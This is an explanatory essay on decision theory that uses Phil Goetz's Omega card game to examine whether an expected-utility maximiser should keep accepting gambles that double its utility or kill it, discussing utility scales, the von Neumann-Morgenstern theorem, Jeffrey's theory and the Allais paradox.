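# Should a maximiser accept gambles that change its own utility?

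## The card game and the argument for playing it

The card game is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Phil Goetz described it in 2009, in the comments on his online essay "Exterminating life is rational". A powerful being named Omega offers the player an infinitely large deck of cards. Half of the cards carry a star, a tenth carry a skull, and the rest do nothing. Each time the player draws a star, Omega doubles the player's utility for the rest of their life. If the player draws a skull, Omega kills them. The question is how many cards the player should draw.

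A second essay on the same forum uses a simpler deck with no neutral cards. Nine draws in ten double the player's utility, and one in ten kills the player. Both games involve a doubling offer, a gamble that doubles the player's utility if won and kills the player if lost.

Goetz raised the game as a possible problem for his own essay, which argued that a society of rational agents could destroy all life because each agent would accept a small chance of catastrophe for a benefit. His main example was the first atomic bomb test. Some of the bomb's makers had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, and they went ahead. Goetz thought this was an easy decision for people who stood to lose the war. More generally, he reckoned that a one per cent improvement in an agent's utility over its lifespan balances a one per cent chance of destroying everything. The card game is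 the same kind of trade, but its much larger numbers make it look less reasonable.

### Expected utility

The vocabulary comes from decision theory. An act is something the agent can do, and an outcome is a way things may turn out. A gamble is an act with several possible outcomes, each with some probability. The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers it to the alternatives. To find the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

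EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Here A is the act, o ranges over the possible outcomes, P is probability and U is utility. A maximiser is an agent that chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. A maximiser therefore takes the umbrella, even though the best outcome is possible only without it.

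Decision theorists disagree about what "given A" means in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice. This disagreement doesn't matter in the card game, because the decision to draw has no bearing on which card is on top.

Utility is distinct from money, though the two are easily confused. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper may not. The lottery gives both men the same chances of the same sums, so the sums must be worth different amounts to them. Bentham and Mill took utility to be pleasure or happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary decision theorists mostly treat it as a measure of preference, both between gambles and between guaranteed outcomes.

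The card game offers to double the player's utility, which already takes diminishing returns into account. Diminishing returns are the most natural reason to refuse, and they would be a good reason if the prize were twice the money, since that does not make a life twice as good and nobody would risk death for it. But if each further million matters less to the player than the last, Omega has to provide more millions, or something else altogether, until utility has doubled. The prize doesn't have to be selfish either. A parent can prefer dying to the death of a child, and Omega might double the utility of a player with similar preferences by doing something for other people. The scale used to measure utility determines what the numbers mean beyond the order of the player's preferences, including what it means to double them.

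### Omega

Omega is a stock character in such puzzles. LessWrong, the forum where Goetz posted the game, describes it as a hypothetical superintelligent being, most often the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and compares it to Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that could calculate the whole future from complete knowledge of the present. According to *Omega troll*, a longer and partly joking LessWrong entry, Omega has made no known error about human behaviour in hundreds of experiments. It can adjust outcomes so finely that a person is exactly 100 times happier about one improvement than about the next. It has never lied about an experiment or left out an important feature, and it carries out its threats, even when that means destroying thousands of lives.

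In the card game, Omega must understand the player's preferences well enough to work out what would count as a doubling, and must be able to bring it about. Omega doesn't need to predict how many cards the player will take, so the game hardly relies on its ability to predict.

Writers on these puzzles stipulate that whoever offers the gamble is honest and able to pay, so that everyone answers the same question. A player who suspects that the stars will not pay out has a good reason to refuse, but the same suspicion would justify refusing free money. Such doubt is sensible but does not solve the puzzle, just as suggesting a second boat does not solve the puzzle of the farmer who must ferry a fox, a goose and a bag of grain across a river.

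Some readers of a related puzzle found the stipulation hard to accept. One argued that no agent could ever gather enough evidence to trust such a being completely, and that a rational agent who met one would sooner conclude that its own brain was malfunctioning. That may well be right about how a person should respond to such an offer. But the game tests expected utility maximisation only if the maximiser believes the offer, and the objection doesn't address what it should do in that case.

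### From the first draw to the last

If death has a utility of 0 and the player's present life has a utility of 1, a star leads to a life with a utility of 2.

| Card | Utility of the result | Chance in Goetz's deck | Chance in the simpler deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles utility | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Does nothing | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Kills | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

One draw from Goetz's deck has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.4. One draw from the simpler deck has an expected utility of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. Refusing has a utility of 1, so a maximiser draws from either deck.

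The margin is wide, and a maximiser would still draw at much worse odds. If w is the chance of a doubling and d the chance of death, one draw has an expected utility of 2w + (1 − w − d), or 1 + w − d. On these utilities, a maximiser accepts whenever a doubling is even slightly more likely than death. For example, it would draw from a deck with 51 stars and 49 skulls in every hundred cards, because the expected utility is 1.02, which is more than 1. Most people would find this much harder to accept than drawing from the simpler deck, where the expected utility is 1.8, but both conclusions follow from the same calculation.

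Goetz put his case briefly. Written out, the argument for playing on has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The player is a maximiser.
2. Omega can double the player's utility, however high it already is.
3. Death has a utility of 0, and the player's present life has a utility above 0.
4. The reasoning that supports one draw supports every later draw too.
5. So the player goes on drawing until it dies.

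The first three premises are enough to justify drawing the first card. The fourth is plausible because another draw from Goetz's deck always has an expected value 1.4 times what the player already has. After one star the player's life is worth 2 and another draw is worth 2.8. After three stars the figures are 8 and 11.2. The deck is infinite, so earlier draws do not change the odds. Each star raises the player's potential loss and potential gain in the same proportion. Stopping therefore never has the higher expected value, and a player that keeps drawing will eventually turn up a skull.

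Goetz was fairly sure that a believer in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics would play this way. In that interpretation, every possible result of a chance event occurs in some branch of reality, so some versions of the player keep winning. But he held that anyone who maximises expected utility would do the same, whatever their view of physics.

### What the argument puts in question

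If drawing cards until death is plainly a mistake and the argument is valid, then at least one of its premises is false. Goetz suspected it was the first, that maximising expected utility is the right thing to do.

Goetz had another reason for suspecting it, from an earlier essay, *Average utilitarianism must be correct?* (2009). A maximiser cares about the average utility of its possible futures, not how evenly the utility is spread among them. It values two equally likely futures worth 10 and 0 exactly as much as two worth 5 each. An average utilitarian judges a society by the average utility of its members and is just as indifferent to how that utility is distributed. Goetz concluded that one must either accept average utilitarianism or stop defining rationality as maximising an expectation. The simpler deck fits his description, since refusing gives the player ten equally likely futures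 worth 1 each, while drawing gives nine worth 2 and one worth nothing.

The comparison with societies is open to doubt. Premise 1 usually rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. One of those axioms is independence: an agent who prefers A to B must also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B, if the alternative outcome is the same in both cases. In a reply to the essay, Wei Dai pointed out that the corresponding rule for groups of people is far from obvious. Adding the same third person to two groups can change which is more equal, and so which one somebody who values equality prefers. This weakens the step from single agents to societies, but it does not save premise 1. Another commenter, gjm, thought that independence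 assumed too much even for a single agent, since it implies that any wish to reduce the spread of one's possible results is irrational.

Another argument for premise 1 is that an agent who maximises expected utility will do well in the long run, over many choices. This gives the premise little support here, because a player who follows the rule in this game does not survive that long.

The argument depends a good deal on premise 3. Suppose the player gives death a utility of −10 and its present life a utility of 1, and that a star still doubles the player's utility. One draw from the simpler deck is now worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8, so the maximiser refuses. But a player who starts with a life worth 2 would accept, because its draw is worth 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6. A low value for death can therefore keep a player out of the game without giving a player already in it any reason to leave. Death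 may also not have one fixed value. Dropping dead the day after winning a lottery seems very different from dropping dead at the start of years of torture. And a player who cares about other people will value the world it leaves behind, which may be good or bad.

The difficulty with premise 4 is that a series of draws may differ from a single draw repeated. Someone who settles on a stopping point in advance compares whole plans, while someone who decides card by card compares one more draw with none. *Lifespan Dilemma*, by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, describes a closely related game with the same tension. An agent can choose a good chance of living, say, 10^(10^10) years, or it can accept near-certain death for a chance of perhaps 1 in 10^1000 of living unimaginably longer. The first option seems better whatever lifespan the second one offers. But a long chain of steps can lead from the first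 to the second, and each step looks attractive by itself.

The prizes must also not affect later draws if every draw is to resemble the first. One reader of Goetz's game asked whether a star could grant superpowers, such as X-ray vision for spotting the skulls or a body that could not be killed. The rules have to exclude such prizes, even though many people would consider them a considerable improvement in their lives.

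That leaves premise 2, which raises at least three doubts. First, doubling a utility may not mean anything definite, since the numbers stand for preferences. Second, Omega may not always be able to find a further prize. A reader of the original discussion guessed that he would draw no more than ten cards, because he could not imagine anything he would accept in exchange for a 0.999 chance of death. If his preferences really are like that, an honest Omega would eventually have to admit that it had nothing left to offer him. Third, the player may be thinking of happiness or years of life when it hears the offer, and a maximiser can turn down a gamble that doubles either of those. If the promise does concern the utility revealed by the player's own choices among gambles, then Omega is promising a prize good enough for the player to want the gamble, and it is unclear whether the player has anything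 left to decide.

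## What doubling means on an ordinal and on a cardinal scale

Whether Omega's promise has a definite meaning depends on the kind of scale utility is measured on. Measurement theory distinguishes scales by their allowable transformations, the ways of changing the numbers that preserve all the information in them. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, are two ways of recording the same temperatures. A statement that is true in Celsius but false in Fahrenheit reflects the choice of numbers, not how hot anything is.

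On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers means anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, an example from Patrick Suppes. Topaz scores 8 and talc scores 1, and topaz ranks higher because it can scratch talc but not vice versa. If a mineralogist multiplied every score by 5 and added 17, talc would score 22 and topaz 57, and the new scores would be as good as the old ones. It therefore makes no sense to say that topaz is eight times as hard as talc.

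On an interval scale, we can compare the sizes of differences as well as the order. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, since 68 is not twice 50. Cardinal utility is utility measured on an interval scale. Doubling makes sense without further explanation only on a ratio scale, such as length, where zero means no length and only the unit is arbitrary. A plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

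| Scale | Allowable transformations | Example | Does "double" have a fixed meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Mineral hardness | No |
| Interval (cardinal) | Multiply by a positive number, add any number | Temperature in degrees | No |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Length | Yes |

### What a ranking leaves open

Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto came to doubt that numerical utilities made sense. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, they held that people's choices are the only secure foundation for claims about utility. Someone who picks tea over coffee reveals which they prefer, but that single choice does not reveal by how much.

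According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an ordinal utility function exists for any finite set of options as long as the agent's preferences are complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). The function can assign any numbers that rank the options in the agent's order of preference.

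If Omega were promising to double an ordinal utility, it could keep its promise by giving the player a biscuit. An ordinal utility function only has to put outcomes in the right order, so it can assign 0 to death, 1 to the player's present life, and 2 to the same life with one extra biscuit. The biscuit then doubles the player's utility, but hardly anyone would accept a one in ten chance of death for it.

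A constructed example shows how the arithmetic goes wrong. Death, the present life and the prize rank in the same order in both rows below. The gamble is one draw from the simpler deck, with a 90 per cent chance of the prize.

| Death | Present life | Prize | Expected utility of drawing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | Draw, since 1.8 is more than 1 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.9 | Refuse, since 0.9 is less than 0.95 |

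The same thing happens to the walker with the umbrella if the utilities change from 10, 5 and 0 to 8, 4 and 2. The ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is more than the 4 for taking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the two sets of numbers must describe substantially different preferences, since otherwise the recommendations of expected utility theory would change whenever someone redescribed the problem.

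Better odds would not settle the choice if we know only how the maximiser ranks the outcomes. Let death have utility 0 and the prize utility 1, so that the present life has some utility u between them. A gamble with a chance p of the prize, and death otherwise, has expected utility p, so a maximiser accepts it when p is greater than u. The ranking fixes only that u lies between 0 and 1, so whatever the odds, short of certainty, some values of u favour accepting and others favour refusing.

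A ranking of outcomes is still enough to decide between some gambles. One gamble has first-order stochastic dominance over another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of a result at least that good, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. In the card game, the two chances to compare are the chance of a result at least as good as the present life and the chance of a result as good as the prize.

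| Option | Chance of at least the present life | Chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1 | 0 |
| Simpler deck | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Goetz's deck | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Half stars, half blanks, no skulls | 1 | 0.5 |

The simpler deck dominates Goetz's deck, because it has the same risk of death and a higher chance of the prize. The deck without skulls dominates refusing. But neither the simpler deck nor Goetz's deck dominates refusing, and refusing does not dominate either of them.

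The reason why dominance marks the limit is easiest to see if expected utility is written as a climb from the worst outcome:

EU = U(death) + P(at least present life) × [U(present life) − U(death)] + P(prize) × [U(prize) − U(present life)]

A ranking requires only that both differences, or steps, in square brackets be positive. If one gamble has at least as good a chance at each step and a better chance at one of them, it has the higher expected utility whatever the sizes of the steps. If each gamble has the better chance at one step, either can have the higher expected utility, depending on those sizes. Even a single skull among a million stars creates this second case, because refusing then offers a slightly better chance of survival. A ranking alone therefore can't settle whether to accept, however favourable the deck becomes.

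### How gambles fix a cardinal value

The missing information is how large one step is compared with the other. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed to get it from the agent's preferences among gambles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can find out where Bangkok lies between the other two by offering the traveller a choice between Bangkok and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam.

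The open textbook chapter *Utilities* describes the procedure as a search. We start with a lottery of 100 tickets, 50 for the best option and 50 for the worst. If the agent prefers the middle option to this lottery, we move some tickets from the worst option to the best, and if the agent prefers the lottery, we move some the other way. We stop when the agent is indifferent. Suppose Amsterdam is the worst option, Bangkok the middle one and Cardiff the best, and the agent is indifferent when Cardiff has 75 tickets. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, which is 0.75 if Amsterdam is at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and 4 if Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff at 5.

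*Utilities* explains such a result by saying that the middle option is 75 per cent as desirable as the best one. That is true only when the worst option has a utility of 0, because the procedure measures where the middle option lies between the worst and the best. On the scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok's utility of 4 is 80 per cent of Cardiff's, although the traveller's preferences are the same.

This way of measuring assumes that the agent values a gamble at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem replaces that assumption with four conditions on preferences over certain outcomes and gambles: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires the agent to ignore whatever two gambles have in common when choosing between them. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

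The theorem is that, for a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function U represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected U. This function is the agent's von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utility. The functions that represent the same preferences are exactly those of the form aU + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number.

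Replacing U with aU + b, where a is positive, turns every expected utility E into aE + b, because the probabilities in a gamble add up to 1. The order of the gambles therefore stays the same. Once two outcomes have numbers, the agent's answers in the lottery procedure determine the number of every other outcome, so the zero and the unit are the only free choices.

The conditions are plausible, but people have challenged each of them. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which an agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. The agent will trade A for B and B for C, and then pay to get A back. Completeness is more doubtful, because it isn't obvious that an agent must be able to compare teaching two more people to read with helping two more people to reach the age of sixty.

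Many people would say that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the tiny chance of being run over. Their behaviour therefore fits continuity better than their opinions do. A player of the card game who really would refuse any chance of death, whatever the prize, violates continuity and so has no VNM utility for Omega to double.

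Maurice Allais gave a well-known counterexample to independence in 1953. Many people prefer a lottery in which all 100 numbered tickets pay $2,400 to one in which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But if those 66 tickets pay nothing in both lotteries, many of the same people prefer 33 chances of $2,500 to 34 chances of $2,400. The change affects both lotteries equally, so independence requires the preference to stay the same. People often explain that they don't want to give up a certain gain and take a small risk of getting nothing. A card player who puts a special value on certain survival may have similar preferences, and would then not be a maximiser.

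### Double from where?

Cardinal utility removes the difficulty with the ranking. If the player's VNM utilities for death, the present life and some particular prize are 0, 1 and 2, then the player draws from the simpler deck, and rescaling can't change that. Adding 10 to each value gives 10, 11 and 12, so drawing is worth 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 10 = 11.8, still more than the 11 for refusing.

But Omega has promised whatever outcome has double the utility of the player's present life, not a particular prize, and that outcome depends on where the utility scale has its zero. In the constructed example below, the player's preferences stay the same and only the constant added to every utility changes.

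| Added to every utility | Death | Present life | Double the present life | The same outcome on the original scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 22 | 12 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −3 | −3 | −2 | −4 | −1 |

When the added number is 10, Omega has to provide something twelve times as far above death as the present life is. When it is −1, the present life has a utility of 0, and Omega can keep its promise by doing nothing. When it is −3, the doubled outcome is worse than death. In general, adding b puts the doubled outcome at 2 + b on the original scale, so a suitable choice of zero can make "double" refer to any outcome. Changing the unit has no such effect, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the doubled outcome the same.

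The offer can be repaired by measuring from death. Omega promises a prize that lies twice as far above death as the present life does:

U(prize) − U(death) = 2 × [U(present life) − U(death)]

Adding b to every utility leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every utility by a multiplies both sides by a. The promised prize is therefore the same on every version of the player's VNM scale. Setting death at 0 is a convenience that makes "twice as far above death" equivalent to doubling the utility number.

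The repaired promise can also be stated in terms of choices. The prize is an outcome that would make the player indifferent between keeping their present life and tossing a fair coin for the prize or death. Omega could find it with the lottery procedure, by keeping 50 tickets for death and 50 for the prize and improving the prize until the player was indifferent. A maximiser then accepts the gamble whenever the chance of winning is above one half, though whether that makes acceptance true by definition is a separate question.

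The repair also explains why a maximiser could refuse the simpler deck when death had a utility of −10, the present life 1 and the prize 2. Measured from death, the present life is worth 11 and the prize 12, so the star improves the player's position by only an eleventh. A star that doubled the distance from death would lead to a life worth 22 above death, and drawing would be worth 0.9 × 22 = 19.8, against 11 for refusing. A low utility for death therefore gives a maximiser reason to refuse only if Omega measures the doubling from a point other than death.

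In an online discussion of the simpler deck, one reader asked what would happen if the losing card brought 50 years of torture, or 15 seconds of fingernails on a chalkboard. In either case one can set the loss at 0, the present life at 1 and the prize at 2. But a prize twice as far above torture as the present life is would have to be extraordinarily good, whereas a small treat might be enough if the loss is the chalkboard. So we can't tell how good a prize at 2 is unless we know which outcome is set at 0.

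The repair gives an odd result for a player whose life is worse than death. If the present life is at −1, doubling its distance from death moves it to −2, so the star is the worse card to draw. Such a player would refuse the simpler deck but accept one with more skulls than stars. The argument for playing on excludes this case, because its third premise places the present life above death.

### Deaths that differ in value

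Measuring utility from death requires death to have a single utility. Dying after a lottery win seems much worse than dying before years of torture, which suggests that it doesn't have one. Part of the difference, however, comes from the lives that death cuts short. Even if death has the same utility for both people, the lottery winner loses a great deal by dying, while the prisoner loses nothing worth having.

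That may not account for all of it. People can care whether they die with a project finished, or whether their children are provided for. Decision theory deals with this by describing outcomes in enough detail to include whatever matters to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy lemonade. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so drinking it in each kind of weather has to count as a different outcome. Likewise, dying before the first star and dying after it can be different outcomes with different utilities.

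This affects the second draw but not the first, where only one death is at stake. Suppose death before the first star has a utility of 0, and the player has drawn one star, so life is now worth 2. If the star has already paid for the children's education, death may now be worth 1. If it has given the player a lot of unfinished business, death may be worth −1. Omega could measure the next doubling from the original death or from the death the player now risks.

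| Utility of dying now | Prize, measured from the original death | Chance of winning at which the player is indifferent | Prize, measured from the death now at stake | Chance of winning at which the player is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| −1 | 4 | 3/5 | 5 | 1/2 |

So doubling still has a meaning despite the objection, but Omega has to specify which death it measures from. If Omega always measures from the original death, the prizes follow the familiar series 2, 4, 8, but the odds the player needs can change from draw to draw. If Omega measures from the death at stake in each draw, the player always needs even odds, but the prizes no longer follow the series. With the simpler deck, the choice matters only if the player is strongly averse to dying after a star. When Omega measures from the original death, a maximiser refuses the second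 draw only if dying on that draw has a utility below −16.

### When beliefs and utilities vary together

The repair relies on the VNM uniqueness clause, but Richard Jeffrey's prominent version of expected utility theory has a weaker one. His theory assigns probabilities and utilities to propositions, including propositions about what the agent does. The utility of a proposition is its news value, or how pleased the agent would be to learn that it was true. Jeffrey gives a proposition that is bound to be true a utility of 0, since it is no news. On that convention the agent's prospects as a whole also have a utility of 0, so doubling it would leave it at 0.

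Measuring from death doesn't fully solve the problem here. Ethan Bolker proved the theorem on which Jeffrey's theory rests, and in it the agent's preferences fix probability and utility only as a pair. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, one can replace a probability P and a utility U by

P′ = P × (1 + λU) and U′ = U × (1 + λ) / (1 + λU)

for a range of values of λ, without changing the preferences they represent. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gives death, the present life and the prize probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and utilities of −1, 0 and 1. The prize is then twice as far above death as the present life is. With λ = 1/2, the probabilities become 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8 and the utilities −3, 0 and 1. The prize is now 4 above death and the present life is 3 above it, so the prize is no longer a doubling. Both descriptions fit the same preferences, because a less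 likely death can be a worse one.

James Joyce showed in 1999 that probabilities become unique, and utilities unique up to the choice of zero and unit, if the theory also includes the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely than others. The player in the card game can make many of these judgements because they know how many stars and skulls the deck contains. This fixes the probabilities at 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which rules out the second description.

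### Which cardinal utility?

Even a player with a unique cardinal scale may have more than one kind of cardinal utility. Nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall used a utility index to analyse choices between certain outcomes, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's index concerns choices between gambles. Daniel Ellsberg distinguished the two in a 1954 article on measurable utility. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, credit him as the first to clarify the peculiar sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern had used the utility function.

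Economists continued to disagree about how much the new index measured. William Baumol argued in 1958, in a passage quoted by Econlib, that in the neoclassical economist's sense it was "just an ordinal measure". His claim is compatible with the theorem. For choices between certain outcomes, any function that keeps the order works as well as VNM utility does. VNM utility also carries information about how the agent ranks gambles, but that information need not measure how much more satisfying one outcome is than another.

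Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe Suppes's position as a form of cardinalism in which utility represents differences in preference and still has an empirical connection with choice. On such a scale, it makes sense to say that someone prefers the prize to their present life as strongly as they prefer their present life to death.

Strength of preference and VNM utility can give different distances between the same three outcomes. Suppose that a player's strength of preference puts death, the present life and the prize at 0, 1 and 2, but the player's choices among gambles put them at 0, 0.95 and 1 on the VNM scale. The prize is twice as far above death as the present life is on the first scale, but only about 5 per cent further on the VNM scale, so the player refuses a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the prize and a 10 per cent chance of death. These are the same two rows of numbers that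 showed why a ranking was not enough, but here both scales are cardinal and both are correct. The player is cautious about risking a good life for a better one. A maximiser is guaranteed to accept Omega's offer at better than even odds only if the offer doubles the distance above death in VNM utility.

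## Whether the answer is true by definition

If VNM utility comes from the player's choices among gambles, then calling a prize a doubling of utility already implies how the player would choose. The card game could not then show whether that choice is wise. A commenter, conchis, made this argument in 2009, when the forum was discussing the game. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought the game still tested something.

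### An offer the player already wants

The argument has three steps:

1. A player's VNM utilities record the player's preferences among gambles.
2. A prize worth double, measured from death, is therefore one for which the player will want the gamble at better than even odds, as in the simpler deck.
3. So "I will double your utility" is a roundabout way of saying "I will give you a prize good enough for you to accept".

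On this reading, advice to maximise expected VNM utility is not much use to the player. It amounts to "have consistent preferences, and take the gamble if you prefer to".

Suppose somebody would refuse. If their preferences satisfy the VNM axioms, the refusal shows that the prize was not worth double to them, and an honest Omega would not have said it was. If their preferences violate the axioms, they have no VNM utility for Omega to double. Either way, they have not turned down a doubling. Conchis concluded that the question is only whether someone who should maximise expected utility should maximise expected utility. Even a person who rejects expected utility theory can answer yes, so the answer is not evidence for or against the theory.

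A constructed example shows that the second step relies on more than a definition. Suppose Omega measures the player's utilities without mentioning the gamble it plans to offer, using a third outcome, paradise, which the player ranks above the prize. The player is indifferent between their present life and a 25 per cent chance of paradise (with death otherwise), and between the prize and a 50 per cent chance of paradise (again with death otherwise). If death is set at 0 and paradise at 1, the present life is at 0.25 and the prize at 0.5, so the prize doubles the player's utility. By the player's own answers, a draw from the simpler deck is as good as a 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 per cent chance of paradise, so it beats the present life.

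The player might still not want to draw from the deck. Conchis could correctly reply that such a player never had a VNM utility. But the player has learned from the offer that their preferences are inconsistent, and they still have to decide which one to revise.

### Nesov's test

Nesov replied that people are not formally rational. They argue with themselves about what to do because they don't fully know what they prefer, and they need a reason to adopt expected utility as their method. He proposed treating the method as a tool with two settings, a set of probabilities and a function that assigns numbers to outcomes, whether or not anyone calls that function "utility". Whatever the settings, the tool recommends taking a gamble with a good enough chance of doubling the function's value. Nesov argued that if a person concludes after careful reflection that they should refuse, no settings will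 make the tool give the same answer.

Conchis answered that the function also appears in Omega's promise, so we need to know what Omega is offering to double. If it is the function that represents the person's considered preferences among gambles, then the promise implies that the person would accept on reflection, and the disagreement Nesov described cannot arise. If it is something else, such as happiness, the person may well refuse, but the VNM axioms do not require anyone to maximise expected happiness. The two commenters eventually agreed that the offer needs to be specified more fully and that not every way of specifying it is useful.

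Conchis was right that nobody with a VNM utility function can prefer to refuse a particular prize that would double their utility at better than even odds. Nesov's test works better if it covers all prizes together. Someone might consider one prize after another, including a longer life, safety for their children and an end to disease, and decide that a 90 per cent chance of any of them would not justify a 10 per cent chance of death. Conchis's argument can't refute this judgement, because the judgement doesn't mention utility. The judgement rules out every utility function on which some available prize doubles the value of the person's present life. Nesov went too far in saying that it would rule out every utility function. A function with a highest value may leave no room for a doubling, and conchis had already pointed out that Omega could not honestly make the offer to someone with such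 a function.

### What the numbers stand for

Conchis's argument assumes that preferences among gambles define utility, which many philosophers deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls those who accept the assumption constructivists. Their opponents allow other evidence about a person's utilities, such as introspection. These opponents have to be realists, meaning that they take utility to be something real in the person, such as strength of desire. A constructivist can also be a realist, or can regard utility as just a convenient summary of preferences.

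Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, draws a similar contrast between mentalistic and behaviouristic interpretations. Philosophers typically adopt the mentalistic interpretation, on which utilities are psychologically real. Economists more often adopt the behaviouristic one, on which utilities merely represent preferences. Okasha prefers the mentalistic interpretation for describing how people choose, but argues that we need the behaviouristic one to say how they ought to choose.

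If Okasha is right, conchis's reading is the natural one for a theory that gives advice, but it gives little advice. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of José Luis Bermúdez's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports the objection that a theory cannot restrict choice in novel situations if utility only measures preference and choice reveals preference. Omega's offer is novel, and a player who has never thought about it may have no settled preference to consult. The theory can add only that their answer must fit their other choices.

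Philosophers still disagree about this. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even those who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires should accept the economists' view of preference. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, rejects recent philosophical defences of the view that ties preference to choice.

The word "utility" adds to the confusion. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome complains that economists use it both for a person's good and for the value of a function that represents the person's preferences. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that we could replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's (VNM) utility scale with its square, and then describe the same behaviour as maximising the expected square root of utility. Their scale is convenient, but Arrow thought it had no special ethical significance. John Harsanyi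 held in 1975 that VNM utility shows how important various goals are to a person. Broome sides with Arrow against this argument, which he thinks mistakes a technical term for ordinary English, but he adds that Harsanyi's own work supplies a better argument.

Arrow's squared scale shows how much conchis's argument depends on the choice of scale. Suppose that death, the present life and a prize have VNM utilities of 0, 1 and 2. On the squared scale they have 0, 1 and 4, and the player's choices are the same. If Omega doubled the squared utility instead of the VNM utility, the prize would be at 2 on the squared scale but only about 1.41 on the VNM scale. A 60 per cent chance of that prize would be worth about 0.6 × 1.41 = 0.85, which is less than the present life's 1, so the player would refuse. They would accept a 60 per cent chance of a VNM doubling, because it is worth 1.2.

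If utility is instead a strength of desire that the player has before considering any gambles, doubling it does not settle whether to accept the gamble, as the earlier example of the cautious player showed. To justify accepting, the player needs a further principle, that a gamble is worth the average strength of desire for its outcomes. A sensible refusal would be evidence against that principle, so the card game could test it.

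### The Allais choices

Even someone who derives utilities entirely from preferences can avoid conchis's conclusion by rejecting independence, the axiom that whatever two gambles have in common should not affect the choice between them. Allais's counterexample to independence appeared earlier with prizes of around $2,400. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with much larger sums, which is presented here as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

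| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Risky | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Safe, without the common prize | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Risky, without the common prize | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer the safe lottery in the first pair and the risky one in the second. The first preference requires

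0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million) + 0.01 × U($0)

and the second requires the opposite inequality. No utility function satisfies both, however steeply the value of money falls off.

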